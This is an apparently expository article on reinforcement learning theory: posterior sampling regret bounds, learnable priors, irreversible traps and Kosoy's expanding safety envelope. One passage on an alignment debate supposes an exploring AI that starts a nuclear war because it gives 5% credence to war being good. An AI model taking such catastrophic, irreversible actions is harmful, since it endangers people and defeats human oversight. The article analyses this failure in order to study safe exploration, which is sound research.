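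The bird's first step confirms this. The bird loses 0.4 if Lever 1 is generous and it drew the stingy hypothesis, and 0.2 in the reverse case. Each case has probability 0.25, so the expected regret is 0.15. The expected estimation error is also 0.15. Half the time, the bird steps on Lever 1 expecting 0.9 when the average over its prior is 0.6, which contributes 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. When it steps on Lever 2, the error is zero.

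Russo and Van Roy developed this kind of argument for bandits and also bounded the effect of a wrong prior. If each environment's true probability is at most c times the agent's prior probability for it, the agent's average regret is at most c times what it would be if its prior were correct. So a bird that gives the generous hypothesis probability 0.1, when the right figure is 0.5, has at most five times the average regret it would have if 0.1 were right.

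### How data shrinks the error when the environment resets

The first bounds for MDPs apply to environments that return to a starting state after every episode of H steps. The agent draws a new MDP from its posterior at the start of each episode. Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions, T the total number of steps and K = T/H the number of episodes. Regret here is the total undiscounted reward lost over all T steps.

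The proof follows the policy πₖ one step at a time. At each step, the drawn environment's reward and next-state probabilities may differ from the true ones. The effect of an error in the probabilities depends on how much the reward still obtainable differs between the possible next states. Goo and Hong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, write the estimation error for an episode as the expected sum of these one-step errors along the agent's path in the true environment. Errors therefore contribute only at the states and actions the agent reaches, where it also collects new data.

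After n tries of an action in a state, the observed frequencies of the next states typically differ from the true probabilities by about √(S/n) in total. By the lemma, the drawn environment is as likely as the true one to lie within that distance of the frequencies. No more than H of reward is at stake in an episode, so a single step contributes an error of at most about H√(S/n). Adding 1/√n over N tries gives at most 2√N. There are SA pairs of a state and an action, and their tries add up to T. The sum of the terms √N is largest when every pair gets the same number of tries, which makes it √(SAT). Multiplying by H√S gives a bound of

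Õ(HS√(AT)),

where Õ means that the expression leaves out constant and logarithmic factors. Osband and colleagues proved this bound in 2013, and it holds for any prior over such MDPs.

Resets limit the reward lost through any mistake to H, because the agent leaves even the worst state at the end of the episode. They also put the agent and the optimal policy in the same position at the start of every episode. Agrawal and Jia (2017), in *Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning*, stress that without resets the optimal policy's path can be entirely different from the agent's, which they think makes proofs for the episodic case hard to extend.

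Osband and Van Roy (2017) later reduced the dependence on S, lowering the bound to Õ(H√(SAT)). The improvement comes from measuring the error in one number, the expected value of the next state, instead of the errors in all S transition probabilities. Their proof assumes that the agent's beliefs about different states and actions are independent. This excludes most priors over a short list of environments, because under those priors one surprising observation can change the agent's beliefs about every other state and action.

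Goo and Hong removed this assumption in September 2026. The difficulty is that the drawn environment's transition probabilities and values come from the same random draw, so their errors can be correlated. Their proof compares the drawn and the true probabilities separately with the observed frequencies. It can then pair each environment's probabilities with that environment's own values, which are fixed once the environment is. This leaves a term for the difference between the two sets of values, which they show is small when regret is small. The resulting bound is Õ(√(SAH³K)), which equals Õ(H√(SAT)), plus a term of order S²AH² that grows only logarithmically with K. It matches the known lower bound for MDPs whose rules may change from one step of the episode to the next. If the rules are the same at every step, the lower bound is smaller by a factor of √H. Osband and Van Roy conjectured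 in 2017 that posterior sampling matches that bound too.

Posterior sampling can also work without a model of the environment. In *Q-learning with Posterior Sampling*, Agrawal, Agrawal and Azati (2025) keep a probability distribution over the value of each action in each state, and prove a bound of Õ(H²√(SAT)). The table converts these bounds to an average loss per step for 20 states, 4 actions and episodes of 10 steps, with the omitted factors set to one and lower-order terms left out.

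| Expression | Status | T = 1 million | T = 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| H²√(SAT) | proved, sampling action values | 0.89 | 0.089 |
| HS√(AT) | proved, any prior | 0.40 | 0.040 |
| H√(SAT) | proved, any prior | 0.089 | 0.0089 |
| √(HSAT) | conjectured, same rules at every step | 0.028 | 0.0028 |

In this example, the extra term in Goo and Hong's bound is the larger of the two until about 320,000 episodes, or 3.2 million steps, so the figure of 0.089 at one million steps is too favourable.

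The main alternative to posterior sampling is optimism, in which the agent acts as if it were in the most favourable environment that its data do not rule out. Regret splits in the same way, except that the first bracket is at most zero with high probability instead of zero on average. Osband and Van Roy (2017) prove that the Bayesian regret of posterior sampling is at most about twice the regret bound of any optimistic algorithm whose proof takes this form. However, optimistic algorithms have bounds for each environment separately. As *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) notes, a bound on the average over a prior allows the agent to learn poorly in some environments, and this led researchers to combine sampling with optimism.

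Researchers have also extended the method beyond finite state spaces. *Posterior Sampling Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes for Continuous Control* (2026) proves sublinear regret for unbounded state spaces.

### Learning without resets

Without resets, some assumption has to rule out the two buttons from the first section, an example that Osband and Van Roy also use in their 2016 note. The usual assumption is that the MDP is weakly communicating, which means that its states fall into two groups. The agent can get from any state in the first group to any other state in that group, and it eventually leaves the second group for good under every policy. The best long-run average reward is then the same from every state, as in a communicating MDP, so there are no traps. The machine with only the upgrade option also has no traps, but it fails even this weaker condition, because an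 agent that always waits never leaves the old machine and an agent that upgrades can never return to it.

A second problem is when to redraw. If the agent redraws too often, it may abandon each plan before the plan yields its reward, and if it redraws too rarely, it fails to use what it has learned. Optimistic algorithms often wait until the number of times the agent has tried some action in some state has doubled. For posterior sampling, this makes the length of a period depend on the true environment, and the lemma may then fail to cancel the first bracket. Osband and Van Roy found this mistake in an earlier proof and gave a counterexample in which the agent has one action, whose reward is always 1 or always 0 with equal probability. The agent redraws after the first reward of 1, or after 1,000 steps without one, so the error lasts one step if it wrongly expects 0 and 1,000 steps if it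 wrongly expects 1. Each case has probability 0.25, so the expected errors over 1,000 steps add up to 249.75 instead of cancelling.

Ouyang, Nayyar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Unknown Markov Decision Processes*, solved this by adding another rule. Their agent redraws when the number of times it has tried some action in some state has more than doubled since the last draw, and also whenever the current period has lasted one step longer than the previous one. The length of a period still depends on the true environment, but the agent knows an upper limit on it when it draws. The proof applies the lemma to this limit, which adds at most one unit of reward per period to the regret bound.

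Their bound also depends on the span, which measures how much total reward an agent can lose by being in the worst state instead of the best one. If the best states pay 1 at every step and the worst state is ten unpaid steps away from them, the span is 10. Let B be an upper limit on the span in every environment that the prior allows. Regret is now T times the best average reward per step, minus the reward that the agent collects. Its average over the prior is at most

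(B+1)√(2SAT log T) + 49BS√(AT log(AT)).

The first term covers the at most √(2SAT log T) redraws, each of which adds at most B to the regret because it can leave the agent in a bad state for its new policy. The second term is the estimation error. The total is Õ(BS√(AT)), the same as the first episodic bound with the span in place of the episode length. The assumption about the environments guarantees both a single best average reward and a finite span B.

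The bound has such large constants that, with 20 states, 4 actions and a span of 10, it exceeds T until T is nearly 10 billion. The regret can't exceed T, so the bound is uninformative until then. In simulations, the algorithm still did better than the existing algorithms with known regret bounds.

### Discounting as a setting of the algorithm

Counting tries is impractical when the agent rarely sees the same state twice. In *Posterior Sampling for Continuing Environments*, Xu, Dong and Van Roy (2022) instead have the agent redraw its sampled environment with probability 1−γ at each step and follow the policy that is optimal in that environment for the discount factor γ. The agent keeps its policy at each step with probability γ, so the policy's expected undiscounted reward until the next redraw equals its discounted value. The lemma applies directly to the redraw times because they do not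 depend on the environment or the policy.

For γ = 1−√(SA/T), they prove a Bayesian regret of

Õ(τS√(AT)).

Here τ is an upper bound on the optimal policy's reward averaging time, which is the largest difference, over all starting states and all numbers of steps n, between the policy's expected total reward in n steps and n times its long-run average reward. With 20 states, 4 actions and T = 100 million, γ is about 0.9991, so the effective horizon is about 1,100 steps and the agent resamples about 90,000 times.

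In this result, the agent plans with γ, but its regret is undiscounted and measured against the best average reward per step. Xu and colleagues note that at a fixed γ the regret per step does not vanish, so γ has to increase with T. Their proof first bounds a different regret, which restarts at each redraw from the agent's current state. By that measure alone, an agent in a trap would incur no regret. To get from this regret to the undiscounted one, the proof assumes that every environment is weakly communicating, which limits the difference in the best discounted total between any two states to 2τ.

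Bounds on undiscounted regret can also be turned into statements about discounted regret. Let xₙ be the expected loss at step n, and let Rₙ be the total loss up to and including that step. Then

(1−γ) · Σ γⁿxₙ = (1−γ)² · Σ γⁿRₙ.

If Rₙ is at most c√n for every n, the right-hand side is at most about 0.89 · c · √(1−γ). The algorithm of Ouyang and colleagues doesn't need T as an input, and its bound holds for every T, so the conversion applies. Its normalised Bayesian regret, counted from the first step, is at most of order BS√(A(1−γ)), up to logarithmic factors. Changing the benchmark from the best average reward to the best discounted value adds at most B(1−γ). Posterior sampling therefore meets the criterion for any prior over weakly communicating MDPs with S states, A actions and a common limit B on the span. The same calculation works for the episodic bounds if the environment resets.

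### General environments

*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* drops the assumption that the environment is a small MDP, or even an MDP. The prior can cover any countable set of environments that includes the true one. The agent draws an environment from its posterior, follows that environment's optimal policy for one effective horizon, and then draws again. The paper proves that this agent is asymptotically optimal on average, meaning its expected shortfall relative to the optimal policy, measured from the current point onward, goes to zero over time. This result needs neither resets nor recoverability, because the shortfall excludes past losses.

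To explain why the agent learns, Leike divides the environments it might draw into three kinds. Some lead to policies that are nearly optimal in the true environment, so drawing them does no harm. Others overestimate the available reward, and the agent discovers this by trying to collect it. The rest underestimate the reward, as the stingy hypothesis about Lever 1 does. A bird that acts on that hypothesis steps on Lever 2, so it gets no evidence against the hypothesis until it draws a better one and collects more seeds than the stingy one predicted.

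The paper gets from there to sublinear regret by using the recoverability condition from the previous section. This condition is very strong at a fixed γ and easier to meet if the effective horizon lengthens over time. For example, if step t has weight e^(−√t)/√t, three steps without reward forfeit about 1.5% of the remaining value at step 10,000 and 0.15% at step 1,000,000. With a lengthening horizon, every weakly communicating environment with finitely many states is recoverable, even if the agent can't fully observe the state.

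The horizon must not grow too fast. If it grows in proportion to the time elapsed, the agent may repeatedly spend a fixed share of its total time exploring, and regret can be linear. The discount function must also give some weight to every step, since the agent has no reason to avoid losses at a step with zero weight.

These restrictions apply to the discounting the agent uses to plan, so its regret can still be judged with an ordinary discount factor γ. By the conversion above, sublinear total regret implies that normalised regret goes to zero as γ approaches one. Since normalised regret never exceeds 1, its average over a countable list of recoverable environments also goes to zero. The paper gives no rate of convergence, so we can't tell from this argument how close to one γ must be for regret to be small.

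### A button that the agent cannot test

To see what happens without recoverability, suppose that an agent earns 0.5 at every step until it presses a button, which it can do only once. With probability 0.95, the button is deadly, and pressing it makes every later reward 0. With probability 0.05, it is excellent, and pressing it makes every later reward 1. The agent can learn about the button only by pressing it.

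The Bayes-optimal policy is never to press, since pressing has an expected value of only 0.05. If the button is excellent, the agent misses out on 0.5, so the policy's Bayesian regret is 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025.

A posterior sampler, by contrast, presses the button as soon as it draws the excellent hypothesis. Until then it learns nothing, so the probabilities at each draw remain 0.95 for deadly and 0.05 for excellent. It has pressed by the k-th draw with probability 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which is about 0.95 for k = 60. If it redraws at fixed intervals, it is almost certain to press eventually. As γ approaches one, the weight on the time before the press tends to zero. The agent's regret then tends to 0.5 if the button is deadly and to zero if it is excellent, so its Bayesian regret tends to 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475, which is 19 times the regret of never pressing.

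The table shows the approach to this limit for an agent that redraws every 100 steps. The last column differs only in that the agent can choose at every step between the button and the safe 0.5, so a press affects only the current reward.

| Discount factor γ | Never pressing, press final | Posterior sampling, press final | Posterior sampling, free choice at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.025 | 0.059 | 0.046 |
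| 0.999 | 0.025 | 0.185 | 0.032 |
| 0.9999 | 0.025 | 0.403 | 0.008 |
| 0.99999 | 0.025 | 0.467 | 0.001 |

A larger γ helps when the agent has a free choice, because the reward lost while finding out is spread over a longer future, but it hurts when the press is final, because it allows more draws.

Redrawing less often reduces the regret. If the agent keeps each hypothesis for one effective horizon, its Bayesian regret tends to about 0.06. If it keeps each one for much longer, only the first draw matters and the regret tends to 0.0475. It can't go lower, because the first draw alone leads to a press with probability 0.05.

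The lemma still holds in this example. For the first draw, it gives an estimation error of 0.05 × (1 − 0.05) = 0.0475, which equals the regret of an agent that draws only once. The argument fails when it adds up the errors over many draws. In an MDP with resets or a finite span, an agent that makes an error that loses a lot of reward starts the next period with better information and can still do nearly as well as before, whereas in this example the agent gains the information but can no longer use it.

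### The same objection in a debate about AI

A commenter on Kosoy's 2018 research agenda for AI alignment raised an objection of this form. Kosoy had argued that reinforcement learning need not be pure trial and error, since a posterior sampler doesn't have to try something it already knows is a bad idea. The commenter agreed for cases where the AI is certain, but asked about an AI that assigns 5% probability to the hypothesis that nuclear war is good, perhaps because it would eliminate other destructive technologies for a long time. Such an AI would start a nuclear war with 5% probability in each learning period. The commenter expected a roughly Bayesian agent to have a good chance of avoiding very bad outcomes by using what it knows. This agrees with the button example, where the Bayes-optimal agent never presses the button.

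Kosoy replied that the agent would presumably discard the hypothesis that favours war, or give it a much lower probability. The agent's initial policy follows the more probable hypothesis, that war is bad, so it loses much more value if the other hypothesis is true. Kosoy suggested making this precise with a prior that favours environments in which the agent does well. The new prior multiplies each environment's original probability by e^(−β · regret), where β is positive and the regret is that of a slightly perturbed Bayes-optimal policy for the new prior. Since the prior and the policy depend on each other, one has to find a pair that is mutually consistent.

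We can apply this to the button with β = 10 and no perturbation. Never pressing has a regret of 0.5 if the button is excellent and 0 if it is deadly. The probability that it is excellent therefore falls from 0.05 to about 0.00035, and never pressing remains the best policy, which is the outcome Kosoy described. But an agent that samples from the new prior still presses eventually, after about 2,800 draws on average. For posterior sampling, the agent has to discard the hypothesis that the button is excellent, or lower its probability further as γ approaches one, because lowering it by a fixed factor only delays the press.

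The equation has a second solution, in which the agent presses the button. Its regret is then 0.5 in the deadly environment and 0 in the excellent one, so the reweighting raises the probability that the button is excellent to about 0.89, which makes pressing the best policy. This solution exists whenever β is above about 5.9. Starting from the original probabilities, as in Kosoy's reply, leads to the first solution. Kosoy also considered a rule for choosing among solutions that would favour the one with less regret.

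The commenter called the proposal a hack because the agent would assume that its environment is generally favorable to it, with no explanation of why. The commenter preferred to start from specific features of the physical world, such as the tendency of local actions to have local effects that fade over time. Kosoy thought these features were a reasonable starting point, and that several of them implied the world is effectively reversible for humanity as a whole, as long as nobody disturbs it too much.

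## Learnable classes and learnable priors

Posterior sampling fails when an agent can press the button only once, but no other algorithm can make Bayesian regret vanish there either, since even never pressing the button leaves the regret at 0.025. We therefore have to ask whether any algorithm can meet the criterion before asking which one does. The answer depends on the environments that the prior covers.

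### Two definitions

A class of environments is learnable if some family of policies πᵧ, with one policy for each discount factor, satisfies

Reg(πᵧ, μ, γ) → 0 as γ → 1, for every environment μ in the class.

A prior w is learnable if some family of policies satisfies

BR(πᵧ, w, γ) → 0 as γ → 1.

The agent does not know which environment it is in, so the same family has to work in every environment in the class. Its regret may shrink much faster in some environments than in others.

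*Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that a class with a single environment is always learnable, because the family of policies can consist of the optimal policies for that environment. This is true even if every policy eventually ends in ruin. A commenter objected to Kosoy that learnability would rule out any world that obeys the second law of thermodynamics, since some changes in such a world are irreversible. Kosoy replied that learnability rules out only combinations of environments, not any particular environment.

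The two buttons are such a combination. The agent's regrets in the two environments, 1−q and q, add up to 1 at every γ, so they can't both go to zero. Any larger class that contains both environments is unlearnable too, because a family that learned the larger class would also learn the pair.

A guessing game gives an example of a learnable class with infinitely many environments. A light shows red or green at each step, in a sequence fixed in advance. The agent guesses each colour before it appears and gets a reward of 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one. Each sequence is a separate environment, and the class is an infinite numbered list of sequences. The agent can always follow the first sequence on the list that the light has not yet contradicted. Every wrong guess eliminates at least one sequence, so if the true sequence is number m, the agent makes at most m−1 mistakes. Its regret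 is at most 1−γᵐ⁻¹, which goes to zero for every m as γ approaches 1.

### When the two definitions agree

Suppose a prior over a countable class is non-dogmatic, meaning it gives every environment in the class a positive probability. Then the Bayesian regret of a family of policies goes to zero if and only if the family's regret goes to zero in every environment in the class.

For one direction, recall that Bayesian regret is the sum of the terms w(μ) · Reg(πᵧ, μ, γ). None of these terms is negative, so no single term exceeds the sum, and

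Reg(πᵧ, μ, γ) ≤ BR(πᵧ, w, γ) / w(μ).

Because the weight w(μ) stays fixed as γ approaches one, the right-hand side goes to zero if the Bayesian regret does. For an environment with prior probability 0.001, a Bayesian regret of 0.00001 guarantees a regret of at most 0.01.

For the other direction, suppose that regret goes to zero in every environment, and choose any ε > 0. Some finite number N of environments together have a prior probability of at least 1−ε/2. The remaining environments add at most ε/2 to the Bayesian regret, because regret never exceeds 1. In each of these N environments, regret is below ε/2 once γ is above some threshold. When γ is above the largest of these thresholds, the Bayesian regret is below ε. This is a simple case of the dominated convergence theorem, which lets us exchange a limit and an infinite sum if fixed numbers with a finite sum (here, the prior weights)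 bound the terms.

The proof requires N to be finite because the thresholds in an infinite list may get arbitrarily close to one. This happens with the earlier list, which contains one environment for every possible duration of an action's consequences.

The regret averaged over the prior can still vanish as γ approaches 1, and the prior's weights determine how fast. If sequence number m in the guessing game has probability 1/2ᵐ, the bound 1−γᵐ⁻¹ gives a Bayesian regret of at most 0.0099 at γ = 0.99 and 0.0010 at γ = 0.999. If the probability is instead 1/(m(m+1)), which gives more weight to sequences far down the list, these upper bounds are 0.037 and 0.0059.

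By the theorem, whether a prior is learnable depends only on which environments have positive probability. In the two-button example, the prior remains unlearnable if the probability that A is the good button is lowered from 0.4 to one in a billion, even though the minimum Bayesian regret is then only one in a billion. At a fixed γ, an agent can therefore have tiny Bayesian regret and still be certain of ruin in an improbable environment.

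Both conditions of the theorem are necessary. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* points out that a Bayes-optimal policy can perform arbitrarily badly in an environment with prior probability zero. A dogmatic prior that rules out one of the two buttons is learnable even though the pair is not learnable.

Countability matters because a prior over an uncountable class can give each environment probability zero. Suppose the light follows tosses of a fair coin and has no effect on rewards. One action always gives 1 and another always gives 0. A policy takes the bad action until the light first shows red, and the good action from then on. Red usually comes early, so the policy's Bayesian regret is 0.02 at γ = 0.99 and goes to zero as γ approaches 1. But in the environment where the light stays green forever, the policy's regret is 1 at every γ.

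### What the Bayes-optimal family learns

If a countable class is learnable, some family of policies has regret that goes to zero in every environment. By the theorem, that family's Bayesian regret also goes to zero under any non-dogmatic prior on the class. At each γ, the Bayes-optimal policy for that prior has Bayesian regret no higher than this, so its Bayesian regret goes to zero too. By the other direction of the theorem, the regret of the Bayes-optimal family then goes to zero in every environment, so this family learns the class.

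Kosoy describes this result in *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* as a "frequentist" justification for Bayesian agents. A frequentist guarantee holds in each environment separately and does not refer to a prior. Someone who distrusts priors but wants such a guarantee can still use a Bayes-optimal agent, since any non-dogmatic prior provides one in the limit. The choice of prior affects how quickly regret shrinks. If another policy family has regret of at most r in every environment at some γ, the Bayes-optimal policy's regret in μ is at most r/w(μ), which is a weak bound if μ has low prior probability.

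Kosoy also proves that a family learns the class if the difference between its prior-averaged value and that of the Bayes-optimal family goes to zero, so the agent need not be exactly Bayes-optimal. Posterior sampling satisfies this condition for the priors over weakly communicating MDPs discussed in the previous section, because the difference can't exceed its Bayesian regret, which vanishes for those priors.

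For an unlearnable class, a Bayes-optimal policy still exists at each γ, but in at least one environment the regret of these policies does not go to zero.

### From finite lists to infinite ones

Finite classes are often easier to deal with, because a finite list of environments has a largest recovery time and a largest number of states. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* includes a theorem that a countable class is learnable if every finite subset of it is, which extends results about finite classes to countable ones.

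To prove it, number the environments and let family n be a family of policies that learns the first n of them. Since there are only n environments, there is a threshold γₙ above which family n has regret below 1/n in all of them. We can choose these thresholds to increase towards one. Now build a new family that uses the policy from family n whenever γ lies between γₙ and γₙ₊₁. (Below γ₁, any policy will do.) Once n reaches m, the new family's regret in environment m is below 1/n. As γ approaches one, n grows without limit, so the regret goes to zero.

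For each γ, the combined family's policy takes into account only a finite initial part of the list, which gets longer as the agent's horizon grows. This would not work if the same policy had to be used for every γ.

The theorem fails for uncountable classes. In the guessing game, every countable set of sequences is learnable, but the class of all sequences is not. If it were, some family's regret would go to zero in each sequence, and its average regret would then go to zero too, since dominated convergence also works for a prior over an uncountable class. But if a fair coin determines the colours, every guess is right with probability 0.5, so the average regret is 0.5 whatever the agent does.

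### Bandits and finite communicating processes

Every class of bandits with the same finite set of levers is learnable. In one suitable family, the agent tries each lever about (1−γ)^(−1/2) times and then keeps to the one with the highest average reward. With A levers, the trials reduce normalised value by at most about A√(1−γ). By the law of large numbers, the probability of settling on an inferior lever goes to zero as γ approaches 1. At γ = 0.9999, the bird with three levers tries each one 100 times. It loses 0.4 per step on Lever 2 and 0.6 on Lever 3, which adds up to 100 units of reward, or about 0.01 of normalised value. At γ = 0.999999, it tries each lever 1,000 times and loses about 0.001.

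A finite list of communicating MDPs, each with finitely many states, has a largest number of states and a largest span. We can give all the MDPs the same number of states by adding dummy states to the smaller ones, each leading straight to an ordinary state. The bound on posterior sampling then implies that Bayesian regret goes to zero for any prior on the list, and by the equivalence theorem, regret also goes to zero in each MDP. By the finite-subset theorem, the same is true of any countable list of communicating finite-state MDPs with the same actions, even if their sizes have no upper limit.

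A class of finite partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs) is also learnable if each POMDP is communicating, meaning that for any two states, some policy eventually takes the agent from the first to the second with probability 1. In a POMDP, the agent receives only observations that depend on a hidden state, so it can't tell when it has returned to an earlier state. But it can follow a routine that brings it to roughly the same probability distribution over hidden states wherever it began, and then experiment again from there.

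In all these classes, no mistake made within a short time loses much reward in any of the environments. But learning can still be extremely slow. Suppose a lock opens when the agent enters the right 20 bits, one per step, and gives a reward of 1 at every step while it is open. The agent can start again after a wrong entry and can also close the lock, so the process is communicating. Each of the roughly one million possible passwords defines an environment. If all are equally probable, the agent needs about 10.5 million steps on average to open the lock. Its Bayesian regret is about 0.95 at an effective horizon of a million steps and about 0.01 at a billion. Kosoy uses locks of this kind to show that a good general regret bound can't depend only on how much information the agent has to learn and how long it takes to get from one state to another. Here both numbers are about 20, but the learning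 time doubles with each bit added to the password.

### All computable environments

In the guessing game, the list could contain every sequence that a computer program can generate. This class is learnable because there are only countably many programs. No program can carry out the learning policy described above for the full list, but the definition does not require the policies to be computable.

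The class of all computable environments is also countable, but it is not learnable because it contains both versions of the two-button environment. Pressing the wrong button removes all later rewards, whereas a wrong guess about the light does not affect them.

This applies to AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, which is Bayes-optimal for a prior over all computable environments that gives more weight to those with shorter programs. The prior is non-dogmatic, so AIXI's Bayesian regret can't go to zero as γ approaches one. The regret never falls below the prior probability of the less probable button environment, and other such pairs of environments can add to it. No other policy has lower Bayesian regret under the same prior, so the failure is not due to a defect in AIXI's planning.

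A learnable class must exclude at least one of the two button environments. Nothing in the description of the buttons favours one over the other, and Kosoy observes that a rule that treats them alike would have to exclude both. Another option is to fix a base policy and admit only environments in which it avoids traps. Kosoy points out that this is hardly a restriction, because the learning algorithm for any learnable class can serve as the base policy. The condition is more informative if the base policy must be simple to compute.

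### A safe test

A class can be learnable even if its environments contain traps. Suppose that the agent with the two buttons can first run a test that takes k steps, gives no reward and shows which button is deadly. Pressing the wrong button is still final. An agent that knows the environment presses the good button at once and gets a value of 1. An agent that runs the test first gets γᵏ in either environment, so its regret is

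1 − γᵏ ≤ k(1−γ).

This goes to zero for any fixed k. The table compares the test with pressing B immediately, for k = 100 and the earlier credences of 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B.

| Discount factor γ | Bayesian regret, pressing B at once | Bayesian regret, testing first | Upper bound k(1−γ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.4 | 0.634 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 0.4 | 0.095 | 0.1 |
| 0.9999 | 0.4 | 0.010 | 0.01 |
| 0.99999 | 0.4 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

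The Bayes-optimal agent runs the test only if γ is above about 0.995. At γ = 0.99, it presses B immediately and accepts a 40% chance of ruin, because the test's 100 steps without reward would lose even more. The Bayes-optimal family still learns the class, because all its members with γ close enough to 1 run the test.

The test can be imperfect. Suppose that each step of testing gives a reading that is right with probability 0.8, independently of the others. If the agent follows the majority of m readings, it presses the wrong button with probability at most e^(−0.18m). If m grows in proportion to the logarithm of the effective horizon, the risk of ruin and the reward lost to testing both go to zero as γ approaches 1, though some risk remains at every γ. At γ = 0.999, 39 readings are enough to bring regret below 0.04. An agent that always stopped after 39 readings would run the same risk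 at every γ, so its regret would not go to zero.

The agent has to be certain from the start that the test is safe. Adding a third environment, in which A is the good button and the test is deadly, makes the class unlearnable again. Pressing B or testing ruins the agent in the third environment, and pressing A without testing ruins it in the environment where B is good. Whichever the agent does first, it is ruined in at least one of these two environments, so its regrets in them add up to at least 1.

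### Why learnability is hard to check

For a short list of environments, we can check by hand whether a safe way to learn exists. Kosoy states without proof that deciding whether a given prior is learnable is NP-hard in general, which means it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. No known algorithm solves an NP-hard problem in time polynomial in its size, which here depends on the number of states and hypotheses.

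To see why, suppose an agent walks down a corridor with n switches, sets each one up or down as it passes, and can't go back. Each hypothesis specifies three settings, such as "switch 2 up, switch 5 down, switch 9 up", and any one of them immediately opens a door to a room with reward 1 forever. If the agent reaches the end and no door has opened, it gets 0 forever.

Until a door opens, the agent sees only the next switch. It may rule out some hypotheses but learns nothing else, so its policy amounts to choosing a list of n settings in advance, possibly at random. If one list opens the door under every hypothesis, the agent can follow it, and its regret goes to zero because the walk takes at most n steps. If no such list exists, every list fails under at least one of the M hypotheses, so the agent fails with probability at least 1/M under one of them, and the prior is unlearnable. Deciding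 whether such a list exists is 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard problem. Each hypothesis is a deterministic MDP with only n+2 states, and its optimal policy is easy to find.

### The expanding safety envelope

Since no efficient test for learnability in general is likely to exist, Kosoy proposes looking for particular kinds of learnable prior that are easy to recognise. The proposal, called the expanding safety envelope, adds information to each hypothesis. Every hypothesis is a finite MDP and comes with a set F of pairs, each consisting of a state and an action. The set has to meet two conditions:

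- Every action in F is safe under that hypothesis, which means that it belongs to A⁰(s), the set of actions that do not enter a trap from the state s.
- For every state, F contains at least one Blackwell-optimal action.

F may contain all the safe actions, but it doesn't have to. The check then follows an imaginary agent that explores as cautiously as possible:

1. In each state, the agent picks at random among the actions that are in F under every hypothesis it still considers possible. If there is no such action, the agent "explodes", and the check fails.
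2. After enough steps, the agent settles into a set of states that it no longer leaves. It learns the transition probabilities of the actions it takes there.
3. It discards the hypotheses that disagree with these probabilities. With fewer hypotheses left, more actions may be in F under all of them, and the agent returns to step 1 with a larger set of permitted actions.

The process ends when the agent has found enough safe actions to follow an optimal policy, or when it can make no further progress.

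In the safe-test example, pressing A is safe under one hypothesis and pressing B is safe under the other. Only the test is safe under both, so the agent has to run it first. The result eliminates one hypothesis, which makes the good button a permitted action. If we add the third environment, where the test is deadly, no action is safe under all three hypotheses, and the agent explodes at the first step.

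Kosoy argues that a computer can run this check in polynomial time. Under each hypothesis, the sets of states into which the agent may settle do not overlap in the first round, and in later rounds one can treat them as if they did not. If the agent reaches any state in a set from an earlier round, one can add the whole set. This creates no new final outcomes and removes only outcomes that are better than the remaining ones. There are then never more sets to track than there are states.

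A learnable prior can fail the check, and whether it does can depend on how the designer chooses F. For example, a corridor has two switches, and the agent has two hypotheses about its door. Under the first, the door opens if switch 1 or switch 2 is up. Under the second, it opens if switch 1 is up or switch 2 is down. Setting switch 1 up opens the door in both cases, so the prior is learnable. But if F contains all safe actions, the agent may set switch 1 down, which is safe under each hypothesis taken separately. The hypotheses then require opposite settings of switch 2, so either setting makes the agent explode under one of them. If F contains only the faster choice at switch 1, which is up, the same prior passes.

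The check also assumes that the agent learns the transition probabilities exactly. At any γ below one, the agent has limited time and can only estimate them, so it could mistake a deadly action for a safe one. Kosoy left open what regret bounds hold for priors that pass the check.

A second open question is what to do when a prior fails the check. One option is to find the most probable set of hypotheses that passes and have the agent assume that the truth is among them. Kosoy speculates that finding this set may be infeasible, and that an efficient algorithm might only come within some fixed ratio of its probability. This is based on an analogy with the unique games conjecture, an unproved claim about how hard it is to approximate the best solutions to certain constraint problems. If the agent later discovered that its assumption was wrong, it might already be in a trap, and Kosoy would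 want a guarantee that it still tries to avoid further traps.

Kosoy also hopes to apply the method to serious but reversible mistakes. Existing regret bounds depend, through quantities such as the span, on the worst mistake possible in the environment, even if a cautious agent would rarely make it. An agent that treated such mistakes as traps until it knew more might have a much better bound.

For rich priors, however, Kosoy later acknowledged that an agent can discover new safe actions only approximately at best, because it will usually still assign a small probability to some hypothesis under which a given action is deadly. An agent that sometimes took such risks could make more progress, but Kosoy thinks any guarantee of its optimality is probably computationally intractable. A more modest aim would be a lower bound on the agent's performance that applies whenever its current beliefs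 are close to a prior that passes the check.

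## Judging an agent when regret cannot vanish

When a prior is unlearnable, every agent fails the criterion, so the criterion cannot rank a cautious agent above a reckless one. According to *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, what an agent should do where traps are possible is a big open question, and learning theory has no good model for it.

Some researchers would require only Bayes-optimality in such cases. Kosoy has mostly preferred to keep requiring vanishing regret and to look for priors that allow it. A compromise is to compare the agent with the Bayes-optimal policy rather than an agent that knows its environment.

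### Asking only for Bayes-optimality

Bayes-optimality remains a well-defined standard even for an unlearnable prior. The commenter who raised the nuclear war example in discussion with Kosoy preferred a standard of this kind. In the two-button case, the commenter would keep both environments, give up guarantees in the limit, and have the agent maximise expected utility under a fixed prior, much as AIXI does. Kosoy has also called approximate Bayes-optimality the only obvious natural requirement for agents whose prior contains traps.

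Bayes-optimal plans are hard to compute. In *Computational complexity of RL with traps*, Kosoy explains that without traps, posterior sampling gets arbitrarily close to the Bayes-optimal value as γ approaches one, and it runs in time polynomial in the size of an explicit list of MDPs. Posterior sampling fails when there are traps. The known hardness results ruled out only exact Bayes-optimality, so Kosoy asked whether some other efficient algorithm could succeed. A reply showed that the problem is NP-hard even if every environment is deterministic, and even if the agent may miss the best value by an amount of order 1/M, where M is the number of hypotheses.

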